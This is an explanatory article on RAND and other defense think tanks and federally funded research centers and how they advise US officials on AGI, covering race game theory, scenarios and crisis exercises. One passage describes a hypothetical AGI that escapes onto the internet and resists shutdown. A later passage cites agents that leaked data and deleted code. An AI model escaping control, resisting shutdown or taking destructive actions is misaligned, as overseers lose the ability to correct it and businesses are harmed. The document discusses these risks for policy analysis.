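# Defense Think Tanks and Federally Funded Research Centers in Official Thinking About AGI

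## What are defense think tanks and federally funded research centers?

Defense think tanks and federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) are organizations outside the US government that study military, intelligence and foreign-policy questions for the officials who decide them. A think tank is usually a nonprofit that researches public policy and tries to inform or persuade policymakers. It can choose its own subjects as long as it can find funding. An FFRDC works under a long-term agreement with a federal agency, known as its sponsor, to fill needs that the agency cannot meet as well by other means.

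In recent years several of these organizations have begun to advise officials about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all kinds of intellectual work. They also write about the catastrophes that advanced AI might bring, such as mass-casualty weapons, a war between great powers or systems that people can no longer control. RAND, the best known of them, runs four FFRDCs and also does research of its own choosing, as an independent think tank would. Its AGI center is part of that independent research, but a RAND paper on AGI is easy to mistake for a study that the Pentagon ordered.

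### Why officials use outside analysts

The oldest reason for using outside centers is hiring. FFRDCs go back to the Second World War, when the government needed scientists quickly and could not easily recruit them on civil-service terms. Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, which worked on the atomic bomb, are the famous cases. Recruiting on those terms is still a problem. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), a background paper for Congress, explains that many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply to the centers because contractors operate them. Outside analysts also tend to stay in their jobs longer. An analyst can work on one problem for a decade, while a military officer may leave a post after two or three years.

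The other attraction is distance from the chain of command, which makes it easier for analysts to tell a sponsor that it is worrying about the wrong problem. RAND's early work on nuclear strategy is the standard example. In 1951 the Air Force wanted help choosing overseas bases for its bombers, and it paid for the work and opened its data to the analysts. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician at RAND, and three colleagues instead took on the harder problem of whether the bombers would survive a Soviet surprise attack on those bases. They calculated that many would not. Their 1954 report recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using the overseas bases mainly for refueling, and the Air Force moved in that direction. The report reasoned that a nuclear force deters an enemy only if it can survive a first strike, an idea that became a staple of American strategy.

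### The rules for an FFRDC

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, defines federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) in section 35.017. An FFRDC has to meet a "special long-term research or development need" that neither the government's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. A university, a nonprofit or an industrial firm may operate one, either as an independent organization or as a separate unit of a larger one. The sponsoring agency funds and monitors the center and is responsible for its overall use.

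An FFRDC gets more access than a normal contractor to government employees, facilities, and sensitive data, including the proprietary data of the government's suppliers. In return, it must work in the public interest with objectivity and independence, disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, and stay free of organizational conflicts of interest. A missile manufacturer, for example, would have a conflict of interest if it advised the Pentagon on which missile to buy, especially if it had read its competitors' files. For the same reason, an FFRDC may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms. It may work for agencies other than its sponsor, but only when the private sector does not offer the work.

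A sponsoring agreement runs for at most five years. To renew it, the sponsor must review whether the need still exists, whether someone else could meet it, and whether the center has kept its objectivity. The head of the agency must then approve the result. In practice, these relationships last well beyond five years. RAND has operated its Air Force center since 1946, and Gallo cites an Energy Department laboratory that has worked under the same contract since 1964.

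One provision matters more than the rest for understanding RAND. The ban on competing binds the FFRDC and leaves the parent organization free, along with the parent's other units. *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten version of the rules, keeps that exception in plain terms. A parent can therefore run an FFRDC for the Army in one part of the organization and, in another, take foundation grants or study whatever it is willing to pay for itself. (The rewrite moved the section to subpart 35.4 and hardened some of its language: competing on the strength of privileged access used to be "not the Government's intent", and now an FFRDC "must not" do it. GSA, the General Services Administration, has told its purchasing staff to follow the new text in place of the codified one.)

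Pentagon centers work under tighter limits. The sponsor must approve every piece of work before it goes on contract. Congress also caps the staff-years these centers can spend on Defense Department work. Defense officials have told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that demand runs well above the cap, so work gets pushed into later years. Since 1993 the annual defense appropriations bill has barred the department from setting up new FFRDCs. Research on a new subject like AGI therefore has to fit an existing center's mission and compete for its staff time, or be done and funded elsewhere.

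Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the centers meet their duty of independence. Gallo reports that GAO examined the Pentagon's five study centers in 2019 and found that their conflict-of-interest policies and practices followed the rules. This is somewhat reassuring, but analysts could still have softened conclusions for a sponsor. In 2022 GAO found that the Pentagon office in charge of the whole program had no yearly information on how well the centers performed.

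Private contractors have a different complaint, that FFRDCs take work away from them. Their trade association, the Professional Services Council, argues that companies now do systems engineering as well as the centers do or better. The council has an obvious interest in making this claim, but the Defense Business Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, accepted much of it in 2016. The board still saw sound reasons to give some work to FFRDCs, including the need to keep confidential information from competitors. Reform may be coming anyway. *OUSW(R&E) Publishes Findings, Recommendations on DOW R&D Reform* (Bennet, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) completed an assessment of its whole research and development enterprise.

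### Laboratories, think tanks and university centers

The country's 41 FFRDCs spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. Nearly all of that money went to centers that build or test things. Twenty-six are laboratories, five do systems engineering, and the remaining ten are "study and analysis centers" that produce advice. In Gallo's figures for fiscal 2024, Sandia, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories, spent about $4.6 billion in federal funds on research, while RAND's four centers spent about $235 million between them. The big laboratories have classified knowledge and computers that a policy institute lacks, and some of them test AI models directly.

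An independent think tank, such as the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) or the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), has no sponsor in the legal sense. Its studies don't need government approval, and no statute caps its staff hours or stops it from competing for contracts. It also has no right of access to government information, so its researchers rely on public sources, interviews and whatever officials choose to share. Officials are free to ignore its findings.

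The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) does similar work at Georgetown University. Although it is a university center, it is not one of the 15 University Affiliated Research Centers that the Pentagon sponsors, such as the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins. Like FFRDCs, those centers have long-term sponsors and access to sensitive information, but they must include education in their mission and can compete more freely for contracts. Universities can also run FFRDCs, as Carnegie Mellon does with the Software Engineering Institute.

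The National Science Foundation maintains the official register of FFRDCs, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026). The February 2026 edition lists every FFRDC in the table below, but not CSET, CNAS or CSIS.

| Body | Type | Founded | Home | Main official audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Nonprofit research organization; runs four FFRDCs | 1948 | Santa Monica, California | Military services, Office of the Secretary of War, Homeland Security |
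| CSET | Policy research center within a university | 2019 | Georgetown University, Washington | Congress, defense and foreign-policy officials |
| CNAS | Independent think tank | 2007 | Washington | Defense officials, Congress |
| CSIS | Independent think tank | 1962 | Washington | Foreign-policy and defense officials, Congress |
| MITRE | Nonprofit; runs six FFRDCs | 1958 | McLean, Virginia | Pentagon, Homeland Security, several civilian agencies |
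| Institute for Defense Analyses | Nonprofit; runs three FFRDCs | 1956 | Alexandria, Virginia | Pentagon, National Security Agency, National Science Foundation |
| CNA | Nonprofit; runs one FFRDC, the Center for Naval Analyses | 1942 | Arlington, Virginia | Navy |
| Software Engineering Institute | FFRDC at Carnegie Mellon University | 1984 | Pittsburgh | Pentagon research and engineering office |
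| Energy Department laboratories | Sixteen FFRDCs under various contractors | Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, 1943 | Across the country | Energy Department, including its nuclear weapons agency |

RAND and MITRE operate FFRDCs, although they are often described as being FFRDCs themselves. An operator can lose an FFRDC. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, which serves the National Science Foundation, passed from RAND to the Institute for Defense Analyses in December 2003. The master list makes this distinction by referring to "portions" of the RAND Corporation.

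### Inside RAND

RAND lists four federally funded research centers within its organization. Project AIR FORCE, founded in 1946, is older than the RAND Corporation. The Arroyo Center has served the Army since 1982. The National Defense Research Institute works for the Office of the Secretary of War, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the Navy, the Marine Corps and the defense agencies. The newest, the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, dates from 2016.

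The National Defense Research Institute is the part of RAND that people usually have in mind, and the government commissions its work. In July 2026 the institute won a task order worth $452.5 million to support the department's policy and planning through research, modeling, simulations and wargames. The contract behind the order could reach $985.6 million, according to *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Research & Analysis Task Order* (Jamison, 2026).

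RAND's staff work in research divisions that do not correspond exactly to its FFRDCs. The Homeland Security Research Division operates the homeland security center, but RAND's *About the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center* lists states, companies, US allies and private foundations among the division's other clients. A paper from a division that operates an FFRDC may therefore have been written for another client.

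RAND's work on AGI comes from a separate division, Global and Emerging Risks, which runs none of the four FFRDCs. Matan Chorev, a former State Department official, has led it since March 2026, according to RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026). Two of its centers are most relevant here. The Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, under Joel Predd, studies how AGI would affect national security and runs games in which players respond to an invented crisis. The Center on AI, Security, and Technology, under Sella Nevo, is more technical. It studies, among other things, how to protect advanced AI systems from theft, how much computing power they need, and whether they could help someone make a biological weapon. RAND formed it from a center on technology and security policy and the Meselson Center, which focused on biological risks.

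RAND describes its research topics as "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests". Its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* is an exception. RAND says the center's work is independently initiated and paid for by gifts and RAND's own operating income, and that donors have no influence over findings. It makes a weaker claim about its Center on AI, Security, and Technology, where "much of" the research is independently initiated and donor-supported. Although RAND gets most of its revenue from the federal government, it says it seeks philanthropic money for questions that may be "too big, too complex, or too new" for its clients.

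When RAND publishes a paper on AGI, that does not mean anyone in government asked for it, approved it in advance or agrees with it. But the paper carries RAND's name, and an official who has relied on RAND's commissioned studies for years may well extend some of that trust to the AGI work. Congressional testimony makes the two kinds of work even harder to distinguish. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) is testimony that Jim Mitre gave to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee as RAND's head of Global and Emerging Risks, and he drew the text from a paper he wrote with Predd. (Mitre has no connection with the MITRE Corporation.) The notes to his written statement include RAND's policy of disclosing who funded its published research, and that disclosure is the surest way to tell a commissioned study from one that RAND chose for itself.

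### What the institutions mean by AGI

There is no agreed definition of AGI, and the definitions in use differ considerably in what they require. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, gives the common definition in its briefing *AGI* as a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people on "the vast majority of cognitive tasks". METR also quotes a 1997 definition from writing on international security, which required systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

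RAND's own wording is looser. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd define AGI as "human-level or superhuman-level cognition across a wide variety of tasks", but in the next sentence they describe the prospect facing policymakers as AI that could match or exceed people in "nearly all economically and militarily significant domains". The second description is more demanding. A model that writes software, translates and drafts contracts at a professional standard arguably meets the first, but falls well short of the second if it cannot also plan a military campaign or manage a factory. An official who hears that AGI may be close would want to know which of the two the speaker means.

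Mitre and Predd do not think the exact threshold for AGI matters much. They call it "unknown, potentially unknowable", and RAND says its center wants to get past "definitional disagreements" to real-world implications. That position is reasonable for planning. Mitre asked senators to imagine an AI company announcing a model that could do the work of a million first-rate programmers. The Pentagon would have to respond to such a model whether or not anyone called it AGI.

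If a think tank predicts AGI within a few years without defining the term, nobody can later tell whether the prediction failed. *A Definition of AGI*, by researchers from many universities and institutes, argues that the lack of a definition hides the gap between today's specialized systems and human-level cognition, and it proposes a quantifiable standard. People who write for officials can avoid this problem more easily by writing about "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Using that term doesn't commit them to a view on when, or whether, machines will match people.

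## What has RAND told officials about AGI?

RAND's advice to officials about AGI begins with a February 2025 list by Mitre and Predd of "five hard national security problems" that AGI could create. Mitre took the list to the Senate a month later. Much of RAND's later work deals with one of these problems, the instability that could come from a race between the United States and China. RAND's researchers disagree about how that race works and what Washington should do about it.

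### Five hard problems

The most dramatic item is the "wonder weapon", a capability that appears suddenly and gives its first owner a decisive military advantage. Mitre's example is an AI system so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's computer defenses that it could destroy the enemy's ability to retaliate in cyberspace.

A "systemic shift" would change the balance of power more slowly, as armed forces adopt AGI on a large scale. Mitre mentions the contest between forces that hide and forces that search for them. For example, a country that relies on mobile missile launchers would lose some of its security if AGI made them much easier to find. He also notes that adopting a military technology has historically tended to matter more than inventing it. That history is some evidence against wonder weapons, since a weapon that decides a war as soon as somebody invents it would be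 an exception. Such an exception may still be worth planning for, but Mitre does not estimate how likely it is.

"Empowered nonexperts" are people who could use AGI to develop weapons now beyond their skills. The AGI would act as a "malicious mentor", explaining each step in terms a beginner could follow. Mitre grants that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one. He worries that the practical work is getting easier too, partly because AI agents may be able to do some of it.

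AGI systems could also become "artificial entities" that act in the world on their own. Mitre imagines an AGI with advanced programming skills that escapes onto the internet and pursues goals its designers never intended. In the worst case, it would resist being turned off, because that would prevent it from reaching its goals.

The remaining problem, instability, could arise without AGI ever being built. If Chinese leaders believed that an American company was about to produce a wonder weapon, they might act against it even if they were wrong about the technology. American leaders could make the same mistake about China.

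In a June 2025 talk, Mitre warned that progress on one of these problems could make another worse. A crash program to build AGI is one example. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build it, in a passage quoted by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that opposes the idea. Such a program would give the United States a better chance of getting any wonder weapon first, and government security might keep the most dangerous models away from amateurs. But the rush would leave less time to check that a system is under control, and China would almost certainly notice an effort of that size.

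*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, is self-defeating. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. If both assumptions are true, the paper argues, a race makes war between great powers more likely and raises the risk of losing control of the technology and of undermining liberal democracy.

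A moratorium on AGI development would have roughly the opposite effects. Researchers would have more time to work out how to control advanced systems, and rivals would have less reason to panic, as long as each could confirm that the other had stopped. Otherwise, a country that kept its word might face a wonder weapon its rival had built in secret. A moratorium would also do little to stop people from misusing existing models.

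Mitre's requests of the government were more modest than either proposal. He wanted national security officials to understand the technology, to experiment with military uses on adequate computers and networks, and to plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes crisis games in which RAND rehearses such contingencies. The steps Mitre wanted would be useful under almost any strategy, and they leave open whether the United States should race, slow down or negotiate.

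### Eight futures after AGI

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight futures that might follow AGI, which it defines as AI able to perform any intellectual task that people can. It arranges them by who comes out stronger and how centralized the development and ownership of AGI become.

| Result | Many actors develop AGI | One actor develops AGI |
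|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In these scenarios, a single country that controlled AGI could gain a large advantage over all others, and that country might be China. If many actors had AGI, democracies might govern it together, or nonstate groups might become strong enough to destabilize the world.

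Pavel and colleagues call the degree of centralization "a crucial determinant" of the outcome, but their scenarios can't establish that, because all four results appear in both columns of the table. An official deciding whether to concentrate American AI development in one national project can learn from the scenarios that such a project could go very well or very badly, but not whether to pursue it.

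The scenarios are not forecasts either. Pavel and colleagues assumed that AGI is possible and will be transformative, and they chose scenarios with large effects, even ones that seemed unlikely. They drafted the scenarios from existing writing on AI and geopolitics, then revised them after 26 interviews. Most of the interviewees were AI experts, and Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios may reflect those experts' blind spots.

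The exercise is more useful when officials use it to check their own plans. It borrows from assumption-based planning, an older RAND technique in which planners identify a plan's assumptions and choose "signposts" that would show one failing. A plan that depends on a long American lead, for instance, assumes that nobody steals the leading model. Evidence of a theft would be a signpost and a reason to revisit the plan.

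### The case for limited cooperation with China

RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (August 2025), by Chase and Marcellino, examines where American and Chinese interests overlap on the five hard problems. It finds some reason to cooperate on every one, and lists cooperation as the only incentive on two, empowered nonexperts and artificial entities. A terrorist with an engineered virus would threaten both countries, as would an AI system beyond anyone's control, and neither country could manage these dangers alone.

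The incentives are mixed elsewhere. Both militaries will compete to turn AI into power, and the Chinese military already wants to use it for influence operations, with realistic deepfakes and messages tailored to particular audiences. Wonder weapons are the hardest case because they create incentives for conflict as well as competition. A country about to get one might be tempted to use it, and its rival might feel forced to strike first. Even so, both governments would benefit from steps that make an accidental war less likely.

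In November 2024 the leaders of the United States and China agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Chase and Marcellino suggest building on this modest precedent by looking next at ways to keep AI-enabled military systems from accidentally escalating a crisis.

The precedent shows that the two governments can agree on something, but the promise was easy to make because neither had much wish to hand its nuclear arsenal to a computer. A limit on how fast each country develops AI would require both to give up something they want, and each would need to know whether the other was cheating. Two other RAND papers use game theory to examine this harder problem.

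### The race as a game

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised its most famous example, the prisoner's dilemma, at RAND in 1950. In it, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both are better off if both keep quiet than if both betray.

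*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Their economies grow most if they cooperate, but in a single round the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Root then adds wonder weapons, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike, and finds that each strengthens the incentive to compete. The conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation (stopping dangerous AI from spreading) appear only when Root includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse or AI that escapes control.

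*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a separate RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), uses a simple model to show the arithmetic behind such results. Each of two countries chooses between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating by putting less effort into safety. Sabotage is not an option. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff A, and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe. Two countries moving at the same pace are equally likely to be first. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x.

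To illustrate the model with invented numbers, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be one-quarter. One country's expected payoffs at three levels of shared risk are then as follows.

| This country | Its rival | c = 10 | c = 30 | c = 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerates | Baseline | 70 | 50 | 10 |
| Baseline | Accelerates | 30 | 10 | −30 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 50 | 30 | −10 |

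When the shared cost is 10, the country should accelerate whatever its rival does. Accelerating gets it 70 instead of 60 if the rival holds back, and 50 instead of 30 if the rival accelerates too. The rival reasons the same way, so both accelerate and get 50, although both would have got 60 if they had held back.

When the cost is 30, a country no longer gains by accelerating against a careful rival, so two careful countries have no reason to change course. But two racing countries have no reason to either, since a country that slowed down alone would see its payoff drop from 30 to 10. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Each government would now prefer mutual restraint but needs to be confident that the other will choose it too.

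The change comes when c passes (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is what a country expects to gain by accelerating against a careful rival. With these numbers the threshold is 20. A wonder weapon would raise it by making first place more valuable and second place worse. If A rose to 200 and B fell to zero, the threshold would be 50, and a shared cost of 30 would no longer make restraint stable. A wonder weapon would also make preemption more tempting, because a country that expects to come second would have less to lose by attacking.

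The two RAND papers differ on the effect of repeated play. In Root's model, it makes the competition worse. Abraham and colleagues find that it can help, depending on how the game ends. If both countries know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first. If neither knows when AGI will arrive, a threat to start racing later can keep both careful now.

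Suppose that each round has a 10 percent chance of producing AGI, that both countries get the same benefit from AI in the meantime whatever their pace, and that a cheater gets one round's head start before its rival responds. The head start is then worth a tenth of 20, or 2, but the race it sets off lowers the cheater's payoff by 10. Cheating therefore leaves a country worse off, even though a single round of the same game would be a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance of AGI in the next round were above 50 percent, cheating would leave it better off. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while AGI still seems distant. It also depends on catching cheaters quickly, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so heavily.

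Even a large shared danger does not guarantee cooperation. In the last column of the table, a race leaves both countries worse off than if nobody had developed AGI, yet each would keep racing if it expected the other to. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an academic paper from outside RAND, calls a similar situation the "suicide region" and concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. On this view, Root's opening for cooperation is real, but governments would have to change the incentives as well as agree that the danger exists.

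The results also depend heavily on the assumptions:

- **Coming first is a large and lasting advantage.** RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a framework for telling a temporary lead in AGI from one that reinforces itself. If leads are temporary, A and B move closer together and the pressure to race falls. If the country that comes second can copy the leader cheaply and ends up better off, nobody in the model wants to race at all.
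- **One reckless country creates all the risk.** A careful country gains no safety from its care once its rival accelerates, so it may as well accelerate too. Suppose instead that a second racer added more than 20 to the shared cost. Staying careful would then be the better choice even against a racing rival. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related point: if the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe, pausing may be the only stable outcome.
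- **Both governments see the same payoffs.** If Beijing puts the shared cost at 30 and Washington puts it at 10, Washington will accelerate, and Beijing will then follow.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge all these limits. Nobody has measured A, B or c, so an official cannot use the models to determine which game the United States is in. The models do show what would have to change for restraint to become the sensible choice.

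### Is the race itself the danger?

RAND also funded a project with Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, that asked outside experts and one of RAND's own political scientists how a race to AGI would affect international security. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the contributors came to very different conclusions from one another.

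Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks a long, murky approach to AGI would be more dangerous than AGI itself, because governments can easily miscalculate while they are unsure what their rivals have built or intend to do with it. A faster and more transparent race could shorten that period, and AGI might then help governments predict events and understand each other better.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the problem is the speed of the competition. He argues that companies are already cutting corners on safety and security to keep up with one another, and that the consequences will get worse as the systems become more capable. He expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, while also making cyberattacks and biological weapons much easier to develop.

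Kreps's argument requires a race that is both fast and open, which may be hard to get because a company or government that fears losing has good reasons to hide its progress. The collection's editors, who include Mitre and Predd, recognize this difficulty. They say the dispute probably depends on whether Brundage is right about competitive pressure and whether that pressure makes transparency less likely.

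James Fearon, another political scientist, doubts the premise behind fears of the race. He argues that AGI won't let a country destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, or build a perfect defense against them. The country couldn't properly test either plan in advance, and its rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep its systems off the internet or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a country with a huge lead in AGI therefore couldn't safely invade a nuclear power. Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups getting weapons of mass destruction, or using AI to turn a society against itself.

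If Fearon is right, the advantage of building AGI first is much smaller than many officials fear. Still, Karl Mueller, the RAND contributor, points out that a state might attack a rival's AGI program because it fears losing its nuclear deterrent, even if the fear is baseless. He describes three ways to prevent such an attack: protect the program so that an attack looks unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival reassurance and a share of the benefits. Retaliation is the least dependable of these because the victim of a cyberattack or covert sabotage may not be able to show who did it.

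The contributors broadly agree that traditional arms control would not suit AGI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write that inspectors can find nuclear facilities fairly easily, whereas military and civilian AI may be functionally identical. To check what an AI system is for, inspectors would need deep access to a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to distinguish, for example by requiring separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid being shut out of valuable markets. Governments would have to commit to less than under a full treaty, but rivals would still have to agree on standards and enforce them against their own militaries.

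### AGI Rideout

A few months later, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) turned the worry about preventive attacks into a strategy for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the country to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes. They reject an all-out race but do not propose slowing development.

The name comes from nuclear strategy, where "riding out" an attack meant absorbing it without having to respond at once. In a September podcast from RAND (2026), Mueller contrasted the 1950s, when each superpower feared that a surprise attack might disarm it, with the late 1960s, when both had forces that could survive one. Leaders in the later period could therefore wait in a crisis. RAND's study of vulnerable bomber bases had applied the same reasoning in 1954.

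Frelinger and Mueller would apply it to AI in two ways. They would make the American AI ecosystem more resilient, so that an attack on it could achieve less, and they would develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. For example, if American intelligence reported a powerful new Chinese cyber weapon while American power grids and military networks were fragile, the president would be under pressure to act before China could use it. Good backups would give the president time to find out whether the report was true.

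The two researchers compare the transition to AGI to shooting the rapids on an unmapped river. The boats may be racing, but much of the task is staying upright, and nobody aboard controls the current. On the podcast, Mueller said that governments have limited influence over how fast AI advances and cannot see very far ahead. The transition may also last longer than people expect, because AI will probably improve faster in some fields than in others.

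The nuclear comparison is limited because engineers knew by the 1960s what a nuclear weapon could do and could work out how to protect a missile from one, while nobody can test a defense against AGI capabilities that don't exist yet. Some of the measures could also alarm China, which might not be able to tell whether an American program to counter its AI weapons was purely defensive. And if the first country to reach AGI gained overwhelming and permanent power, no preparation would be enough for the country that came second. Frelinger and Mueller think officials are too confident in this winner-takes-all view. Their strategy makes sense if they are right, and much of it, such as more reliable power and computer networks, would be useful even if they are wrong.

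### Resilience as a competitive advantage

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) extends the idea of resilience from military strategy to the economy. The pentathlon consists of five overlapping contests: to develop AGI, to adopt AI throughout the economy, to dominate the global market for AI technology, to use AI for military and intelligence purposes, and to avoid a race to the bottom on safety. Jackson argues that a country that loses the contest to develop AGI could still come out ahead if it handles accidents better.

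Jackson expects many accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, because nobody can foresee how small faults will combine. Companies are now adding unpredictable AI agents to systems of this kind. Jackson lists early examples, including agents that leaked sensitive information and deleted companies' code. He also cites a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte in which only one in five companies using AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

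Most of these incidents would fall far short of a national catastrophe, but the harm could add up. Jackson therefore wants governments and companies to judge AI by its net benefit, meaning the benefit left after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption. He borrows a distinction between the sprint to develop advanced AI and the marathon of putting it to use. The winner of the sprint earns the benefits over many years, and damage from AI incidents reduces them.

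Simple arithmetic, again with invented figures, shows the argument's appeal and limits. Suppose the leading country gains 100 a year from AI and loses 40 to accidents, while a follower gains only 80 but loses 10. The follower nets 70 a year to the leader's 60, so if it starts two years later, it will catch up 12 years after starting. That is soon enough in a long, steady competition, but far too slow if the leader could use those years to increase its advantage. RAND takes that possibility seriously in its work on decisive economic advantage.

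Jackson's four scenarios do not resolve this because they all assume large benefits from AI and vary only the downsides. They also leave out how the benefits and downsides are distributed within a country. His practical advice depends less on long-run forecasts. Safety measures are usually seen as slowing down whoever adopts them, but he gives officials who care mainly about beating China a reason to want them. Companies, local governments and infrastructure operators could start on much of the work without waiting for a national AI policy or an agreement with Beijing.

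### Disagreements inside RAND

Mitre and Predd have said that debate and disagreement drive RAND's work on AGI, and Mitre's Senate testimony carries a notice that its opinions are his alone. Officials can therefore find RAND papers to support several policies, some of which would work against each other.

The sharpest conflict is over sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, writing outside RAND, proposed a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rivals would sabotage any country's bid to dominate AI, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage anyone from trying. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the idea for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* then proposed mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as a possible alternative to threats of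 preventive war. In Root's one-shot game, rational governments end up sabotaging each other and lose the growth they would have had by cooperating.

These positions lead to opposite decisions about, for example, whether to make a data center harder to sabotage. A threat of sabotage deters only if the sabotage would probably work, so both countries' AI projects have to stay vulnerable. AGI Rideout calls for making those projects harder to damage, which would weaken deterrence by sabotage to the extent that it succeeded.

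RAND's researchers also disagree about how much control governments have over AI development. Abraham and colleagues assume that each country sets the pace of its AI development and that companies follow. Frelinger and Mueller doubt that governments can set the pace. If they are right, a promise by Washington or Beijing to slow down would have little effect unless that government also had real authority over the companies.

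In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for goals that the different camps could share. They argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI: a way for people to live alongside it while keeping meaningful control of their lives, and enough stability between rival powers for such a world to be built. Most of their colleagues could probably accept both goals, but an official would still have to decide whether to harden the data centers.

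## What do RAND's crisis games about AGI show?

RAND also puts choices like this one to groups of officials and analysts in its "Day After AGI" exercises. The players usually act as the president's senior advisers, and they have two hours to respond to an emergency involving advanced AI. The exercises are useful for identifying plans, powers and information that the government would want in such an emergency and may not have, but they are poor evidence of how likely the emergency is.

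### How a game runs

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain why RAND chose games in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. They doubt that Washington will deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance, because the possible effects are so large and so hard to foresee. They expect policy to grow out of particular crises, which the government can at least prepare for. The format comes from RAND's older "Day After" exercises, and RAND runs the AGI version on its Infinite Potential platform.

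In a typical game, 10 to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and leads the meeting. Each player takes a post and speaks for its interests, but doesn't have to prepare or imitate anyone who has held it.

The game is set 12 to 18 months in the future. An expert briefs the committee on the crisis, drawing on invented intelligence reports and public information, and answers questions. The players work out what the events mean for national security, discuss courses of action from their fictional staffs, and recommend a response to the president. The story then moves forward and the expert briefs them again. Usually the crisis has got worse, though sometimes it has only taken an unexpected turn. The players debate what to do next, and at the end the facilitator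 asks what they think of their first response. Some groups also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis to prevent it or limit the damage.

A notetaker records the questions that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans, or "playbooks", that someone should have written. The notes also cover needs that players only implied, which leaves RAND's analysts some room for interpretation. The analysts compare the notes from several runs of a scenario and publish an after-action report.

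### Who has played

RAND says it has run hundreds of these simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. In October 2025, Rich Girven of RAND gave a count of 52 runs, using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is 13 or 14 players each time.

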